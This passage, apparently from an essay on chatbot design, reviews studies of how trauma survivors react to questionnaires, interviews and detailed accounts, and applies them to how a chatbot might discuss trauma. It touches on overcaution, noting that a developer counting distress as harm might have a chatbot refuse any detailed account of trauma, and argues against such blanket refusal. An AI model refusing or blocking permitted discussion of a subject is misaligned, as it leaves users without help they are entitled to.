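A developer can apply the same steps to other subjects, such as past trauma, where distress again differs by the kind of discussion. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* reports a study of 100 women with post-traumatic stress disorder who were seeking therapy after violence. Only 8% found the questionnaires distressing, compared with 19% for the clinical interview and 53% for talking about the trauma itself. For a chatbot, asking whether something bad has happened to a user is therefore much milder than asking for the whole story.

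The choice of outcome matters even more for trauma than for suicide. Whether a person's symptoms are worse a month later would be a better measure of harm than distress. A developer that counts distress as harm might forbid any detailed account of a trauma, but treatments such as prolonged exposure are often distressing by design. Of the women assessed, 95% were willing to go through a similar assessment again, and those who found it more of a burden were more likely to complete their treatment.

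Users also differ in how they react. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites a meta-analysis in which about 25% of adults reported distress from taking part in trauma research, but the figure ranged from 4.3% to 50% in the middle half of the studies. *Maltreatment history, trauma symptoms and research reactivity among adolescents* reports on about 380 teenagers in child protection services. When asked whether a questionnaire had upset them more than they expected, they answered 0.91 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. Those with severe trauma symptoms were more upset than the rest.

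Advance warning may reduce the harm. In *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research*, a survey of students in Northern Ireland, those who reported sexual trauma found the questions no more intrusive than other students did. The survey's advertisements stated its topic, so students knew what to expect, and those who dreaded the subject could stay away. A chatbot can do something similar by asking whether the user wants to talk about what happened and making it easy to stop.

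These studies asked people how they felt about taking part but did not compare them with similar people who weren't asked about the topic, so they can't show how much harm differs between engaging with a topic and refusing it. Ethics boards have lacked the same evidence. *Perceptions and Experiences of Research Participants on Gender-Based Violence Community Based Survey* notes the argument that, without data, boards judge the risk of trauma research from personal experience and assumptions.

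The available evidence favors letting a chatbot ask about trauma when a user hints at it, and listen if the user wants to continue. It does not support pressing a reluctant user for details, and a developer could forbid that without banning the subject.
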